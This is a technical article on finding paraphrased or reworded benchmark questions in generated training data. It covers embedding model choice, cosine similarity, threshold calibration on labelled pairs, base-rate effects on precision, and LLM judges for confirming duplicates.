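−log [ e^(20p) / (e^(20p) + e^(20n₁) + … + e^(20n₁₅)) ],

where p is the similarity to the partner and n₁ to n₁₅ are the similarities to the other candidates. Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, used this kind of loss, with the factor 20 and batches of 16, to train embedding models for mathematics.

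If the partner has a similarity of 0.80 and all the others have 0.30, the loss is below 0.001 and the network learns almost nothing from the batch. If one of the others has 0.78, the loss is 0.51. Most texts in a random batch are about different subjects, so a network can get the loss close to zero by recognising subjects. It learns to separate two questions about muffins only if such questions appear in the same batch as non-partners, so many developers deliberately add difficult non-partners.

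Roughly speaking, an embedding model scores two texts as similar if they are likely to be paired in its training data. A question and its answer are paired there even though they aren't equivalent, and few ordinary pairs consist of two problems with different stories but the same solution.

Ye and colleagues tried changing the pairs. They trained models on 118,334 mathematical statements, each in three or four versions, some in English and some in Lean, a formal language for proofs. They tested the models on MELD, a set of 270 pairs of equivalent statements worded in the vocabulary of different fields, such as set theory and category theory. After training, Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the equivalent statement first 27.2% of the time, up from 17.0%. But its score for finding duplicate questions on the forum MathOverflow, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.859 to 0.821. Most contamination checks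 look for something closer to forum duplicates, so a specialised model isn't necessarily better for them.

### Choosing the model

Small English models take little compute and handle plain rewording well. Yang and colleagues tested one on their reworded MMLU questions, on which a 10-word rule scored zero. Its F1 was 0.985 in algebra, 0.985 in sociology and 0.805 in US history. On Chinese translations of the same questions, its F1 fell to 0.179, 0.020 and 0, respectively. A multilingual model scored at least 0.939 on the translations in all three subjects, but only 0.111 on the English rewordings in US history. Anyone whose generator writes in several languages needs a multilingual model.

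These scores come from a fairly easy test, because the non-matching pairs were random. A real search has to pick out each true match from thousands of questions on similar topics. The scores also depend on a single cut-off of 0.5, which may have suited some subjects better than others.

Large recent models tend to do better on mathematics, but a model's rank on a general leaderboard does not reliably predict how well it will do. Spiesberger and colleagues chose llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which was then second on MTEB, a widely used benchmark for embedding models. On MELD, it ranked the equivalent statement first only 2.8% of the time, while Octen-Embedding-8B, a model of the same size, reached 25.0%. The gap was much narrower on the MathOverflow duplicates (0.730 against 0.855). Neither test covers the programming tasks that Spiesberger and colleagues were searching for, but the MELD result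 is one more reason to think their search missed duplicates.

Georgiev and colleagues compared search methods on 1,000 problems, each with 150 candidates that a language model had ranked by relevance. Embedding models trained for reasoning did best, followed by general-purpose ones. All of them struggled in algebra and calculus, where much of the meaning is in the symbols, and the weaker ones relied too much on matching formulas. MTEB scores broadly matched the results but did little to distinguish the strongest models. Georgiev and colleagues say the results also apply to finding duplicates.

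A developer can also test an embedding model on their own data by rewording some benchmark items, planting them in the training set, and counting how many the search returns among the ten closest matches to the originals.

The benchmark and the training questions should be embedded with the same copy of whichever model is used. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) embedded 500 texts with two installations of Qwen3-Embedding-8B with identical weights. The two vectors for the same text had an average similarity of 0.9947, and no pair reached 0.999. On most measures, this made no difference to the search. On the hardest measure, 17 queries succeeded with only one of the installations, and one query succeeded with only the other. Embedding the benchmark through a commercial service and the training data on one's own machines therefore adds avoidable error.

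### The cosine formula and a worked example

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d) / (|a| |b|), with |a| = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + a_d²),

where d is the number of values in each vector. The division by |a| and |b| removes the effect of length, so only direction counts. After normalisation every length is 1, and the cosine is just the sum of products on top.

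Suppose the embeddings have only three values. The two test items are A = (3, 4, 0) and B = (4, 0, 3), and the three training items are X = (4, 3, 0), Y = (0, 4, 3) and Z = (0, 0, 5). All five vectors have length 5. For A and X, the similarity is (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. The full set is:

| | X | Y | Z | Nearest-neighbour similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
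| B | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The nearest training item to both A and B is X. It is very close to A and only moderately close to B.

The mean of the last column is 0.80. Yu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *MathAgent*, call this statistic the average maximum similarity. They compute it from the problem texts alone, using all-mpnet-base-v2. In symbols, for N test items t and training items x, it is

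(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(tᵢ, xⱼ).

Another common statistic is the share of test items whose similarity to their nearest neighbour is above some threshold. Here one of the two items is above 0.9, so the share is 50%.

The average does not show that there is one near-duplicate. If the training items were instead (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), both test items would have a nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.80. The average would still be 0.80, but neither item would exceed 0.9. The effect is worse on a realistic scale. If 20 of 1,000 test items have exact copies in the training data and the other 980 all have a nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.60, the average is 0.608. Without the copies it would be 0.600, a difference too small to notice.

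The average also depends on the size of the training set. Adding a training question can raise a test item's maximum similarity but never lower it, so a million questions will tend to have a higher average than a thousand from the same generator. Averages are therefore comparable only between training sets of similar size. A histogram of the nearest-neighbour similarities, with the closest pairs printed in full, takes little more space than the average and would immediately show the 20 copies.

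### From test to training, or the reverse

The example finds the training item nearest to each test item, which suits measuring how much of the benchmark the training data affects. Finding the test item nearest to each training item suits cleaning the data, because it scores everything that might need deleting. If thirty training questions restate one test item, a search that keeps only the ten training items nearest to each test item will leave at least twenty of them in the data.

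The two directions also give different averages. The highest values in the columns for X, Y and Z are 0.96, 0.64 and 0.60. Their mean is 0.73, compared with 0.80 in the other direction. A search that computes the whole similarity table can report both sets of maxima.

### Exact search and its cost

Exact search compares every test item with every training item. Approximate search first groups the vectors or links them into a network, then compares each test item with only a small part of the data. It is faster, but it sometimes misses the true nearest neighbour, which is the most important item to find in a contamination check.

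For most generated datasets, exact search is fast enough. Yang and colleagues put the total work at MN + M + N for M training items and N test items, since there are M + N texts to embed and MN similarities to compute. Embedding a question of 100 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 trillion arithmetic operations, while comparing two vectors of 4,096 values takes about 8,000. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so comparing one training question with all of them takes about 11 million operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the work of embedding it. Approximate search would speed up only the comparisons, which already take almost no computation. It becomes worthwhile when someone wants to search a very large collection repeatedly after embedding it once.

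Embedding the text also takes little compute. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded about 260 GB of text with their 8-billion-parameter model in two days on eight H100s, Nvidia data-centre processors. This comes to 384 processor-hours, or about 0.7 GB per processor-hour. At that rate, one processor would embed 150,000 generated questions of 300 characters each in about four minutes, and 11 million in about five hours.

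Pretraining data is harder to embed in full because it can run to many terabytes. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only a 1% sample of its pretraining data. A sample can show how common duplicates are, but it cannot show that a particular test item has none, since they may be in the other 99%. *IronLLM* searched the pretraining data for shared runs of five words, giving more weight to rare ones, and used embedding search only for the much smaller fine-tuning set.

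### Topic, structure and changed numbers

In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) wanted to check 12.3 million arithmetic problems for copies of the GSM8K test questions. GPT-3.5-turbo had written the problems as variations on the GSM8K training questions. The team considered a similarity search, but when they grouped questions by embedding, the groups mostly reflected topic, not problem structure. They concluded that embeddings were unfit for comparing maths questions and decided against the search.

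Liu and colleagues counted shared runs of words instead of measuring semantic similarity, after removing numbers and punctuation. Of 11.0 million distinct questions, 22 shared a run of 13 words with a GSM8K test question, and about 38,000 (0.35%) shared a run of eight. Removing the numbers lets this method catch a test question with changed numbers, but it still misses reworded ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they knew of no better check. Many of the 38,000 matches are probably harmless stock phrases, so neither count measures how many of the questions are semantic duplicates.

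Part of the problem was the choice of model. The embeddings came from CodeGen 350M, a small code model with no contrastive training. A language model that can solve a problem does not necessarily produce useful embeddings of it. Yang and colleagues compared embeddings from CodeLlama, another code model, with those from a small sentence-embedding model on rewritten HumanEval tasks. The two were close on Python rewrites (F1 of 0.903 and 0.938), but on translations into C, CodeLlama scored 0.438 and the sentence-embedding model scored 0.774.

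Newer models answer the objection only in part. Alshammari and colleagues (2026), in *MathNet*, had a language model rewrite olympiad problems at three levels of disguise. One original asks for all positive integers n such that, for every divisor d of n, the number d + 1 is prime or also divides n. The light version renames the variables. The medium version replaces "prime" with "has exactly two divisors". The heavy version is about a theatre manager who arranges n seats in rows. Each original then served as a query against a collection of 117,088 problems. The table gives the share of queries for which the rewritten problem came among the ten nearest:

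| Embedding model | Light disguise | Medium disguise | Heavy disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 91.1% | 65.5% | 5.7% |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 76.4% | 68.7% | 3.6% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 86.9% | 81.9% | 15.6% |
| qwen3-embedding-4B | 92.1% | 87.2% | 36.9% |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 96.9% | 91.6% | 53.7% |

Even the small all-mpnet-base-v2 is adequate for finding lightly reworded benchmark questions. The large recent models are much better at finding heavily disguised ones, but even the best of them misses almost half.

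No model ranked the right problem first for more than 15% of the lightly disguised problems, and for heavily disguised ones the rate was practically zero. The test's design explains much of this, because Alshammari and colleagues added near-misses that keep the wording but change the mathematics. The collection also contains the lighter versions of each problem, which count as wrong answers when the heavy version is the target. Real training data may contain fewer such misleading matches, though a generator that writes twenty variations on one seed produces similar ones.

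Rashid and Kellis repeated the test with 500 queries and examined the failures. In one case, a copy of the problem with one inequality sign reversed had a similarity of 0.860 to the original. The true equivalent, which differed only in its variable names, had a similarity of 0.821 and ranked fourth.

They found the same dependence on surface wording in a test without planted near-misses. The test used 336 records of simulated household tasks, and each of the 118 queries called for a record of the same kind of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked a correct record first for 75.4% of the queries. When only records with a different object from the query's counted as correct, the figure was 17.8%, barely above the 15.3% expected by chance.

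Embedding models are particularly weak at detecting changed numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on a thousand financial questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question came with two answers that differed only in the number, such as stakes of 20% and 5%. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models averaged 56% and older designs 51%. With four-digit whole numbers, the overall average was 50%.

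This test requires more than a duplicate search does, since a model has to recognize whether 20% is above or below 15%, while a duplicate search only needs it to register that 20 and 5 differ. Still, the test suggests that numbers have little reliable influence on similarity. That helps if a problem with new numbers counts as a duplicate, because the two age puzzles about Emil and Diane should come out close together. If such problems don't count, the search will return many pairs to reject and may not rank the version with the original numbers first.

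A search that keeps only the closest match, as the CodeAlpaca count did, will therefore miss duplicates further down the list. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked only the closest match, they found a duplicate for 28.4% of CodeForces problems. Checking the closest 100 matches in each training dataset raised this to 75.9%. For the short exercises in MBPP, checking only the closest match found a duplicate for about 90%.

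## Setting the threshold

The search produces a list of question pairs, each with a similarity score. Someone must then choose a threshold, the minimum score at which a pair counts as a suspected duplicate. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless pairs but misses more duplicates. The right value depends on the embedding model, the subject and the definition of a duplicate, so a threshold that worked in one study can fail badly in another.

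### Why the same number means different things

Embedding models use different parts of the similarity scale. Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, studied semantic caches, which store a language model's answers and reuse them for new questions that are close enough to old ones. Two random questions had an average similarity of about 0 with the small embedding model MiniLM, and between 0.69 and 0.76 with gte-base, depending on the collection of questions. The team's threshold for MiniLM was 0.55, which is below that range, and every new question counted as a match when they used it with gte-base.

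The training loss partly explains such differences. The Hugging Face page *bge base en*, which describes one embedding model, reports scores between about 0.6 and 1 and attributes this range to a training temperature of 0.01. In the loss formula given earlier, that temperature would replace the factor of 20 with 100. A lead of 0.05 over the other candidates then lowers the loss as much as a lead of 0.25 does with the factor of 20, so training can succeed even when all the scores are high. intfloat, a developer on the same site, gives a range of about 0.7 to 1.0 for another model trained at this temperature, and adds that the order of the scores matters, not their absolute values.

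Kulkarni and colleagues transferred their MiniLM threshold of 0.55 to gte-base by matching its rank instead of its value. For MiniLM, 0.55 was the median similarity between a question and its nearest neighbour, so for gte-base they used that model's median, 0.85. This keeps the threshold about equally strict but doesn't make it correct. When a language model checked samples of MiniLM's matches at 0.55 in two of the collections, it judged that only 2.1% to 3.9% of the old answers would also work for the new question.

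The right threshold varies by subject, even with the same embedding model. Yang and colleagues plotted the similarities between questions in the same MMLU subject. A threshold of 0.8 suits abstract algebra but misses reworded questions in sociology. Lowering it to 0.4 to catch them would flag many unrelated algebra questions, which probably score high because they share a small vocabulary and often the same answer options. Yang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for MMLU. For HumanEval, they used 0.6 with the same small English model and 0.9 with CodeLlama.

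Cybersecurity resembles algebra in this respect. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), security texts tend to be similar because they share technical terms and come from a limited range of public sources. The team raised its threshold to 0.8 so that general discussions of security would not count as matches.

Teams also disagree about what counts as contamination. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on post-training open models, treats a maths problem with only its numbers changed as contamination, while Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, treats it as a different problem. The original and altered problems usually have high similarity, so a threshold that looks accurate under the first definition can look poor under the second.

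### How the share of duplicates rises with similarity

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how the share of duplicates changes with similarity, using 128,408 pairs labelled by a language model. Each pair consisted of a benchmark item and one of the training texts closest to it. Below a similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1% of pairs were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8, though these last figures are uncertain because few pairs scored that high.

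Spiesberger and colleagues suggest a practical threshold of 0.5 to 0.6, where the share of pairs that are duplicates rises fastest. That share follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 60% to 85%, and the steepest point is about halfway up, at 30% to 40%. Most pairs just above the threshold would therefore be false alarms, which is acceptable if someone checks every flagged pair but not if a program deletes them all. The study also counts pairs that share only an algorithm as duplicates, and a narrower definition would lower the share at every similarity level.

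For MuSR, a benchmark whose items include long murder mysteries, the highest similarity to any training text was only about 0.4. Spiesberger and colleagues read the closest matches and found no duplicates, nor anything that resembled a MuSR problem. This check mattered because a low maximum is evidence against duplication only if a real duplicate would have scored higher. That may not be true of a long story whose plot could reappear with other characters in another setting. Testing deliberately made duplicates, like those planted to test an embedding model, can help to settle the question. When Spiesberger and colleagues compared such duplicates with the originals for three benchmarks, cosine similarity usually separated the duplicates from other pairs better than measures of shared wording did.

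Samples with high similarity scores need to be read too. *From Amateur to Master* (2025) describes a check of 20,685 generated training samples in five subjects. Its reported percentages work out to 25 samples with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a benchmark item, including 12 in psychology and one in mathematics. Even the samples above 0.9 covered only standard topics in the subject.

### Calibrating on labelled pairs

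A developer can find a suitable threshold by labelling pairs from their own data:

1. Sort the pairs that the search returned into bands of similarity, and count the pairs in each band.
2. Draw a random sample from every band, including the low ones.
3. Write down what counts as a duplicate. Then have two people label each sampled pair without seeing its similarity.
4. Multiply the share of duplicates in each sample by the number of pairs in the band. This estimates how many duplicates the whole band contains.
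5. For each possible threshold, add up the bands above it to estimate precision and recall.
6. Choose a threshold by a rule fixed in advance, and test it on pairs that played no part in the choice.

This invented example has 10,000 pairs. The last two columns give the precision and recall of a threshold set at the bottom of each band.

| Similarity | Pairs | Labelled | Duplicates in sample | Estimated duplicates | Precision | Recall |
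|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 50 | 45 | 90 | 90% | 18% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 400 | 50 | 25 | 200 | 58% | 59% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 2,000 | 50 | 5 | 200 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 7,500 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 100% |

Skipping step 4 would overstate recall. Of the 75 duplicates in the samples, 70 have a similarity above 0.8, which suggests a recall of 93% at that threshold. The correct estimate is 59%, because each duplicate found between 0.7 and 0.8 represents 40 pairs.

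Samples of 50 also leave a lot of uncertainty. Finding 45 duplicates among 50 pairs is compatible with a true precision from about 79% to 96%. Finding none in the lowest band is compatible with up to about 6% of its pairs being duplicates, or 450 in total. If there were that many, a threshold at 0.7 would have a recall of 52% instead of 100%. Labelling more pairs in the large, low bands would therefore give a better estimate of recall, though it can't account for duplicates that the search didn't return.

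Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022), in *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, calibrated a threshold like this to check whether 10.4 million training queries included near-copies of the test topics for search engines. One person labelled 100 pairs sampled from different levels of similarity above 0.8. The lowest threshold with a precision of 90% was 0.91.

Two people then reviewed up to five of the closest queries above 0.91 for each topic and confirmed 721 of 827, or 87%. This is close to the target, but the closest queries are probably the easiest cases, so precision across all flagged queries may be lower. The sample gives no estimate of overall recall, because nobody labelled pairs below 0.8.

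Even the best threshold found by calibration may be poor. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), a study of tests for automated fact-checking, used 180 claims that two annotators had labelled as contaminated or uncontaminated, and tried every threshold from 0 to 1 with two embedding models. Accuracy peaked at a threshold of around 0.6 for both models, but at 0.6 it was only 75.6% for one and 82.2% for the other.

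### A calibration that found no good threshold

Xin calibrated thresholds on maths problems with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the better of the two models in the fact-checking study. Xin compared problems from 16 public reinforcement learning collections with six benchmarks. Two reviewers labelled 594 candidate pairs without seeing the similarity scores. They agreed on 89.4%, and a third review settled the rest.

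Before labelling began, Xin fixed five candidate thresholds and decided to use the lowest one with a precision of at least 90%, counting undecided pairs as errors. Xin applied this rule to 448 of the pairs and held back the remaining 146, which came from three other collections and involved different benchmark questions. The table leaves out undecided pairs.

| Threshold | Precision, 448 pairs | Recall, 448 pairs | Precision, 146 held-out pairs | Recall, 146 held-out pairs |
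|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5% | 100% | 16% | 99% |
| 0.85 | 11% | 92% | 28% | 97% |
| 0.90 | 22% | 67% | 67% | 88% |
| 0.95 | 21% | 39% | 82% | 63% |
| 0.98 | 21% | 32% | 70% | 30% |

No threshold came close to 90% precision on the 448 pairs, so Xin did not select one. On the held-out pairs, no threshold reached 90% on both precision and recall.

Some of these numbers are a result of the experiment's design. A pair became a candidate only if its similarity was at least 0.80 or its two texts shared enough wording. Duplicates that never became candidates don't count as misses, so recall at 0.80 is bound to be near 100%. Every rule in the table also flags pairs with a large overlap in wording, and raising the similarity threshold cannot remove those. Among the 448 pairs, all the false alarms at 0.98 came from the wording rule, so the experiment doesn't show how a threshold of 0.98 would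 do on similarity alone. At 0.95, however, the published figures imply that about two-thirds of the pairs added by similarity were false alarms.

At a similarity threshold of 0.90, precision was 22% on one set of pairs and 67% on the other, although the embedding model, subject and reviewers were the same. A threshold calibrated on one collection of maths problems may not work as well on another.

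How much false alarms matter depends on what the threshold is for. At 0.80, the rule would delete 16,067 of the 1,673,514 training items, or just under 1%. Xin had the reviewers check every candidate match for 80 training items. The rule would have removed 59 of them, and 52 of those removals would have been mistakes. A developer who only wants clean training data might accept losing just under 1% of the items, but the number deleted would greatly overstate how contaminated the data was. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a pipeline that uses the same embedding model with a lower threshold of 0.75, but only to help decide which pairs a language model should judge.

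The Tulu 3 team tried embeddings but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a question that merely came from a similar distribution, so they matched runs of eight words instead. Xin's results support their concern about embeddings, but not necessarily their switch to word matching. On the held-out pairs, the wording rule alone had a recall of 30% and a precision of 70%.

### Thresholds taken from convention

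Many checks take their threshold from earlier work. *GSM-SEM* (2026) uses 0.85 to remove near-duplicates from a set of maths problems. It calls this value widely recognised and cites publications going back to 2003, long before current embedding models. *Optimsyn* (2026) also uses 0.85, with the embedding model NV-Embed-v2, and reports contamination scores below 0.01 on every benchmark. With gte-base, 0.85 was the median similarity between an ordinary question and its nearest neighbour, so a threshold of 0.85 would flag about half of all questions. Without labelled pairs scored by the same embedding model, a reader can't tell whether 0.85 is strict or lenient.

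Software defaults have the same problem. *MeanCache* (2024) tested the threshold of 0.7 that the caching tool GPTCache suggests and found that 0.78 was best with the embedding model Albert. For other models, the best threshold was different.

Wang, Prendergast and Lottridge (2025), in *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era*, use a graded similarity scale for exam questions. A similarity of 0.90 or more means a near-duplicate, 0.80 to 0.89 is very high and 0.65 to 0.79 is high. They base the scale on earlier work and call it a heuristic. They applied it to family-medicine questions written by language models, some with confidential guidance from the exam board and some with only public information.

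The comparison of the two groups covered 12 combinations of topic and language model. Average similarity reached 0.65 in three of the 12 with the medical embedding model BioBERT, and in nine with PubMedBERT, another medical embedding model. The questions were the same, so an exam board that followed the scale would make different decisions depending on which embedding model it used.

### Why most flagged pairs can be false

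Precision also depends on how rare duplicates are. Suppose a developer compares 100,000 generated questions with 500 test items. That makes 50 million pairs, of which 200 are duplicates. The threshold catches 90% of the duplicates and gives a false alarm for only one in 100,000 of the other pairs. The result is:

- true matches: 0.9 × 200 = 180
- false alarms: about 50,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 500
- precision: 180 ÷ (180 + 500) ≈ 26%

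About three-quarters of the flagged pairs are false alarms, even though any given unrelated pair is very unlikely to be flagged. Reaching 90% precision with the same recall would require at most 20 false alarms, or one in 2.5 million pairs.

The problem would not show up in a small, balanced test like that of Yang and colleagues, with 100 true pairs and 100 random ones. On such a test, the threshold in this example would find about 90 of the true pairs and almost certainly give no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.41 on the 50 million pairs.

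The same threshold would have much higher precision on heavily contaminated data. For MBPP, Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given test item. At that rate, the 50 million pairs would contain 20,000 duplicates, and precision would be 97%. But when the data is nearly clean, most flagged pairs will be harmless even with a good threshold.

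This accounts for part of the difference between Xin's two sets of pairs. The published figures imply that about 4% of candidates in the calibration set were duplicates, compared with about 11% in the held-out set.

Nearly all false alarms come from pairs of distinct questions on similar topics, so a false-alarm rate measured on random pairs will be too low for a generator prompted to write questions in the benchmark's subject and format.

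### Comparing with a reference level

The simplest baseline for interpreting a similarity score is the average similarity of random pairs from the same data. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) subtracts this average from each word-embedding score, because a similarity of 0.95 sounds high but is unusually low if two random words average 0.99. For training questions, comparing scores with the random average would have shown the problem with using 0.55 in gte-base. However, random pairs don't show how similar two harmless questions on the same topic are.

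A human-written training split comes closer to that. The developer finds each test item's nearest-neighbour similarity to the training split and to the generated questions. If the generated questions are no closer to the test than the human-written ones, the generator has probably produced ordinary practice material. The two sets must be the same size, which for MATH means drawing 7,500 of the generated questions at random.

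Comparing generated questions with a benchmark's training split is less reliable when that split overlaps with the test set. MATH's training split restates some test problems, so a generated set that is equally similar to the test set could restate about as many.

Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, show how much the reference can vary with how the data is split. They computed the average maximum similarity for several datasets, using word counts instead of embeddings. One dataset, AIMed, contains sentences about proteins and has no official test set. When they split the sentences at random, the average was 97 out of 100. When they kept all the sentences from the same document together, it fell to 67, and the F1 of the BioBERT model fell from 77.9 to 64.4. A generated training set with an average of 85 would look safe compared with the random split but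 worrying compared with the split by document.

Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the acceptable level depends on the data and the task, and that it rises naturally when the training data is large and varied. A developer can improve the reference by first removing confirmed duplicates from the human-written split. Another possible reference is a test of the same kind that appeared after the training data was complete. The 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, meets this condition for most of the collections in Xin's study. Its similarity to the training data shows how similar questions can be when nobody could have copied the test, unless the competition's writers reused an old problem.

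## Confirming which matches are real duplicates

No similarity threshold cleanly separates duplicates from other questions on the same subject, so someone has to read the matched pairs. Because a search can easily return tens of thousands of pairs, several teams use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether two items are duplicates. The search then only has to include each duplicate among the candidates the judge will see.

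### Search first, then judge

Yang and colleagues call their version of this method the LLM decontaminator. Its inputs are the training set, the test set, a number k and a prompt template. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty list of contaminated pairs.
2. Take a test item t, and find the k training items with the highest cosine similarity to it.
3. Take one of these training items, c. Put t and c into the template and send it to a strong model such as GPT-4.
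4. The model answers True if c might be a rewording of t, and False otherwise.
5. If the answer is True, add the pair (t, c) to the list.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other candidates, then go back to step 2 with the next test item.
7. After the last test item, return the list.

The method has no similarity threshold, so every test item gets k comparisons, whether its nearest neighbour has a similarity of 0.95 or 0.3. N test items need N × k judge calls, regardless of the size of the training set. For example, HumanEval's 164 tasks need 1,640 calls with k = 10.

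*MegaScience* (2025), which presents science questions for post-training, describes a search in the other direction. For each training question, the team retrieved the five most similar items from 13 benchmarks and had Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct judge whether each was a paraphrase. They removed the training question if any of the five was. This suits cleaning, but the number of judge calls grows with the training set, so 150,000 generated questions would need 750,000 calls. Checking five items per question also increases the chance of a wrong removal. If the judge wrongly labels 1% of non-duplicate pairs as paraphrases and its mistakes are independent, a clean question has a 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% chance of being removed.

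The pipeline that Xin evaluated flags exact matches without using a judge. If any other pair has no verdict from the judge, the pipeline flags it when the wording overlaps heavily, or when the cosine similarity is at least 0.95 and the final answers agree. Comparing answers takes little compute and helps set aside problems with changed numbers, because their answers usually differ. It works less well when the generator's answers are unreliable.

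### How the judge compares with other detectors

Yang and colleagues tested the judge on the same MMLU pairs as the other methods, with 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs for each subject. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Detector | Algebra, English | Sociology, English | US history, English | Algebra, Chinese | Sociology, Chinese | US history, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-word overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
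| English embedding model | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.179 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Multilingual embedding model | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 | 0.939 | 1 | 0.985 |
| LLM judge | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.980 |

The small English embedding model beats the judge on English rewordings in algebra and sociology, but the judge never fails badly. Its lowest score is 0.940, while each embedding model has at least one score close to zero. On HumanEval tasks rewritten in Python, C or JavaScript, the judge scored at least 0.974, and the better of the two embedding models fell to 0.774 on C.

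Yang and colleagues report that the judge was the only method with no false positives on the MMLU pairs. Its precision was therefore 1, so F1 reduces to 2r/(1 + r), where r is recall. Its F1 of 0.940 in sociology means it missed about 11 of the 100 rewordings.

As with the embedding scores, this test was easy because the non-duplicates were chosen at random. In practice, the search gives the judge only the closest training items, which are the hardest to classify.

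The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* gives an example of such a pair. One benchmark question is about the security problem a developer might cause by comparing two strings with "==". The search matched it, at a similarity above 0.75, to a training question about the difference between "==" and "===" in JavaScript. When the team searched the Tulu 3 training data, 83% of GSM8K items had a close match by embedding, but the judge confirmed a match for only 4.4%.

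That gap doesn't measure the judge's accuracy, since nobody labelled all of the rejected pairs. The confirmed shares may also be too low, because the team sent only some of the matches to the judge and left out pairs with a similarity above 0.95. In a training set whose creators had openly used CTIBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, exact matching found 83.1% of the items in one part of the benchmark, but the judge confirmed matches for only 74.9%.

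Xin's labelled pairs are a better test because they all came from a real search and two people had read each one. On the held-out pairs, the rule that includes the judge had 98.1% precision and 98.2% recall, while no similarity threshold reached 90% on both. On the calibration pairs, the rule had 95.5% precision and 98.5% recall. These figures exclude pairs that the reviewers could not decide. Counting those pairs as errors lowers precision to 94.5% on the held-out pairs and 81.2% on the calibration pairs. The calibration figure is below the 90% target that Xin had set for the thresholds.

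The judge's lead comes partly from how contamination was defined. Xin's reviewers did not count problems with changed numbers as contamination. The judge had a separate label for such variants, which the rule does not flag, while a cosine threshold cannot make that distinction.

The rule with the judge removes 1,314 of the 1.67 million training items, less than a tenth of what a threshold of 0.80 removes. It removed six of the 80 training items in Xin's sample. The reviewers found none of these removals clearly wrong but could not decide on one. Even if all six were correct, the result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 39%, so six removals are too few to estimate reliably how often the rule deletes good data.

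### What the judge has to count

The judge needs a definition of a duplicate, and many real pairs fall close to the line.

**Paraphrases and translations** are the clearest cases, but a judge that compares only the task descriptions can still miss a difference between the solutions. Spiesberger and colleagues give an example where both tasks are to sort a dictionary by value, the benchmark's in English and the training item's in Chinese. Their judge labeled the tasks equivalent, but the benchmark's solution lists the largest value first and the training solution lists the smallest first. A student that copied the training solution would return the list in the wrong order.

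**Copies inside another question** cause the opposite problem. Yang and colleagues found a training text that reproduces a HumanEval task (checking whether a whole number is a cube), adds a faulty solution, and asks which line contains the bug. Training on this text exposes the student to the whole test task and nearly all of a working solution. A judge that compares only what the two items ask for could dismiss this pair, which is a good reason to run an exact-match check first.

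**Changed numbers** are harder to settle. In the two GSM8K age puzzles, someone is N years old now and at age T will be half one person's age and twice another's. The other two people's present ages add up to

2T + T/2 − 2(T − N) = T/2 + 2N.

This gives 50 for Emil (N = 19, T = 24) and 47 for Diane (N = 16, T = 30). A student that has learned the steps can solve Emil's puzzle, but only memorising the answer 47 doesn't help. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on such pairs mostly leads to memorised solutions that transfer poorly, though they did not test this.

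Sometimes a changed detail leaves the answer the same. The cybersecurity report includes a benchmark question about whether a certain mobile crane could lift Mount Everest. The training data has the same question about Mount Emei in China, and the answer to both is no. A judge told to ignore pairs with changed details would miss this pair, even though the training data contains the test answer.

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training question as a duplicate if it is a more general version of a benchmark problem. For example, one benchmark task is to return true if two lists share an element, and the matching training task is to list all the shared elements. A student that can do the training task can solve the benchmark task by checking whether the resulting list is empty.

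**A shared key insight** is the broadest criterion. For MBPP, Spiesberger and colleagues told the judge to compare the tasks, not the solutions. For CodeForces, they asked it whether seeing the training problem could help with the test problem. That prompt lists a shared trick as a form of relatedness, but not a general technique such as dynamic programming. The duplicate rates for the two benchmarks therefore measure slightly different things.

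It can also be hard to decide whether a match between factual questions is a real duplicate. A four-option MMLU question asks what "nuclear family" means, and Yang and colleagues count a training item that asks for the term's definition as a rewording of it. Learning the definition is enough to answer the test question, but any introductory sociology course would also teach it.

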